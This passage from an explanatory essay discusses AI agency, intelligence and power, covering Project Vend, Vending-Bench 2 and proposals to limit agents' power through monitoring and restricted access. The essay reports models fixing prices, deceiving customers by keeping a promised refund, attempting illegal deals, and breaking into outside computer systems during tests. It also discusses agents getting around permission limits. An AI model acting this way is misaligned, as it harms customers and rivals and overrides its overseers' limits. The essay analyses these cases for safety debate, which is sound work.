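| Irrelevant documents for a question | 24.5 per answer | 21.5 per answer | 3.0 |
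| Feedback on failed protein designs | 403.0 per protein | 27.6 per protein | 375.4 |

The chess tool rules out illegal moves. Suppose the model gives the move actually played a probability of 25%, and all legal moves together 40%. Removing the illegal moves raises the probability of the played move to 25/40, or 62.5%, and lowers the model's loss on that move from 2 bits to 0.68.

The protein figure should be read more cautiously. The receiver only had to produce a protein that passed the same tests as the original. A system that found one within 32 tries could send the number of the successful try, which took about 6 bits. If it failed, it had to send an exact description of the original, which works out at roughly 1,250 bits. Feedback raised the success rate from 68% to 98%, so nearly all of the reduction in bits came from having to send that description less often.

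A component's value also depends on what the system already has. A second search tool that found the same documents would add almost no value, even if it worked just as well as the first. Qin and Zhang recognise this, and describe their experiments as small and exploratory.

The method measures how much a component helps a system reconstruct or predict, which is closer to intelligence than to agency. A list of legal moves is as useful for predicting a player who wants to lose as one who wants to win. Permission to spend $1,000 might save no bits, but it could greatly increase what an agent can do.

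### A model with a shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested what happens when a model has money to spend. From 13 March to 17 April 2025, a version of Claude managed a small shop, made up of a fridge, some trays and an iPad, in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with customers, while people placed its orders and did the physical work.

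The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. According to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), employees persuaded the model to stock tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claude for this job.

Some of these losses were due to poor equipment. Vedomosti notes that the model had no system for checking what an item had cost, which Anthropic added in the second phase. Others look more like bad judgement. When an employee questioned staff discounts in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the model agreed and announced that it would end them, but was offering them again within days. EVR, the accountant with frontal damage, also knew what he ought to do but didn't do it.

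The shop mostly stopped losing money in the second phase. Anthropic had given it better records, a web browser and a second AI agent as chief executive. It also made the model check prices and delivery times before promising anything, and considered such procedures more useful than the chief executive, who approved most requests to be lenient with customers. But Anthropic had also switched to newer versions of Claude, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the newer models and how much from the other changes.

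How well a shop did also depended on its customers. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a shop at the Wall Street Journal, where journalists did their best to mislead it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that this shop also started with $1,000 and had an AI chief executive, and that it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Pplware's *Teste vending machine* quotes a post in which the newspaper said the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

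Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* compares models more cleanly by giving each the same simulated vending business to run for a year. Each starts with $500 and has to finish with as much money as possible. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of just under $5,500 and Claude Opus 4.6 with just over $8,000. GPT-6 Astra has since averaged about $15,500. Better models therefore achieve much more with the same money and tools.

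These results are also evidence about coherence, since running a business for a year takes many connected decisions. Andon Labs gives a margin of about 7% either side of the average for GPT-6 Astra, and 11% to 19% for the next four models. The most successful model was therefore also the most consistent, although each average comes from only five runs.

A model can be consistent and still pursue something its developers wouldn't endorse. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with competing machines to fix prices and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Pplware adds that the model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. The instructions rewarded only the final balance, so this behavior fits the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly chosen rewards.

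Physical equipment is also of little use to a model that can't operate it. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 failed to connect to a robot dog without human help. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did all the tasks that human teams had completed, about 20 times faster than the fastest team. A similar robot was more useful to the newer model, just as the traveller's second train ticket was more useful once she could recognise the better town.

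### Who starts the work

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as a model in a continuing loop of observing, reasoning and acting. An agent works out its steps as it goes, within limits on what it may spend and do, whereas an ordinary program follows steps that someone wrote in advance.

The loop keeps an agent working once it has started, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) argues that most agents still wait for a request, a schedule or some other outside event to start them, however complicated the work they then do. The paper describes a hypothetical assistant that learns, at about the same time, that an important computer at its user's office is in trouble, that relatives are discussing a school event, and that the user has been sitting still for hours. The assistant may understand all three perfectly and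 still interrupt at the wrong moment or about the wrong thing.

Dias Ferreira concludes that memory, tools and a planner don't make a model an agent unless they are organised so that the system acts when it should and not otherwise. His paper is purely theoretical, but its distinction fits the brain-injured patients, some of whom could plan well when asked but didn't start anything themselves. An agent that has to wait for instructions can still be powerful, because one instruction may set off weeks of work.

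### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people worried about AI should focus less on intelligence and more on power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their ancestors of several thousand years ago, but their knowledge and tools give them far more power. On this view, developers can build very capable systems safely if they limit what the systems may do. Patel similarly separates intelligence from power, but he expects automated firms to become powerful.

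Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs. An assistant that arranges meetings, for example, needs to read a calendar but not to make payments. They also expect organisations to try AI on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. Project Vend partly supports their view. Vedomosti reports that the model tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States, and people could stop these deals because the model had to place its orders through them.

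One reply is that a capable agent can gain power without anyone deciding to give it more. In the simulated business, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,000 using only the permissions it started with. Limiting the starting budget would therefore do little to restrict a successful trading agent's wealth a year later. Its owner would also have to cap the balance, and so give up some of the profit.

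Another reply is that an agent may get around the limits. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this calls for better security, not less intelligent models. But how strong the security has to be depends on how intelligent the agent is, so anyone who wants to limit an agent's power still needs to know its intelligence.

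Dias Ferreira also distinguishes between giving an agent permission to act on someone's behalf and controlling whether it runs. Different people may hold these powers. For example, a shopkeeper might rent an agent from a software company. The shopkeeper can withdraw the agent's permission to order stock, but if the agent has found another way to place orders, only someone who can block its access or switch it off can stop it.
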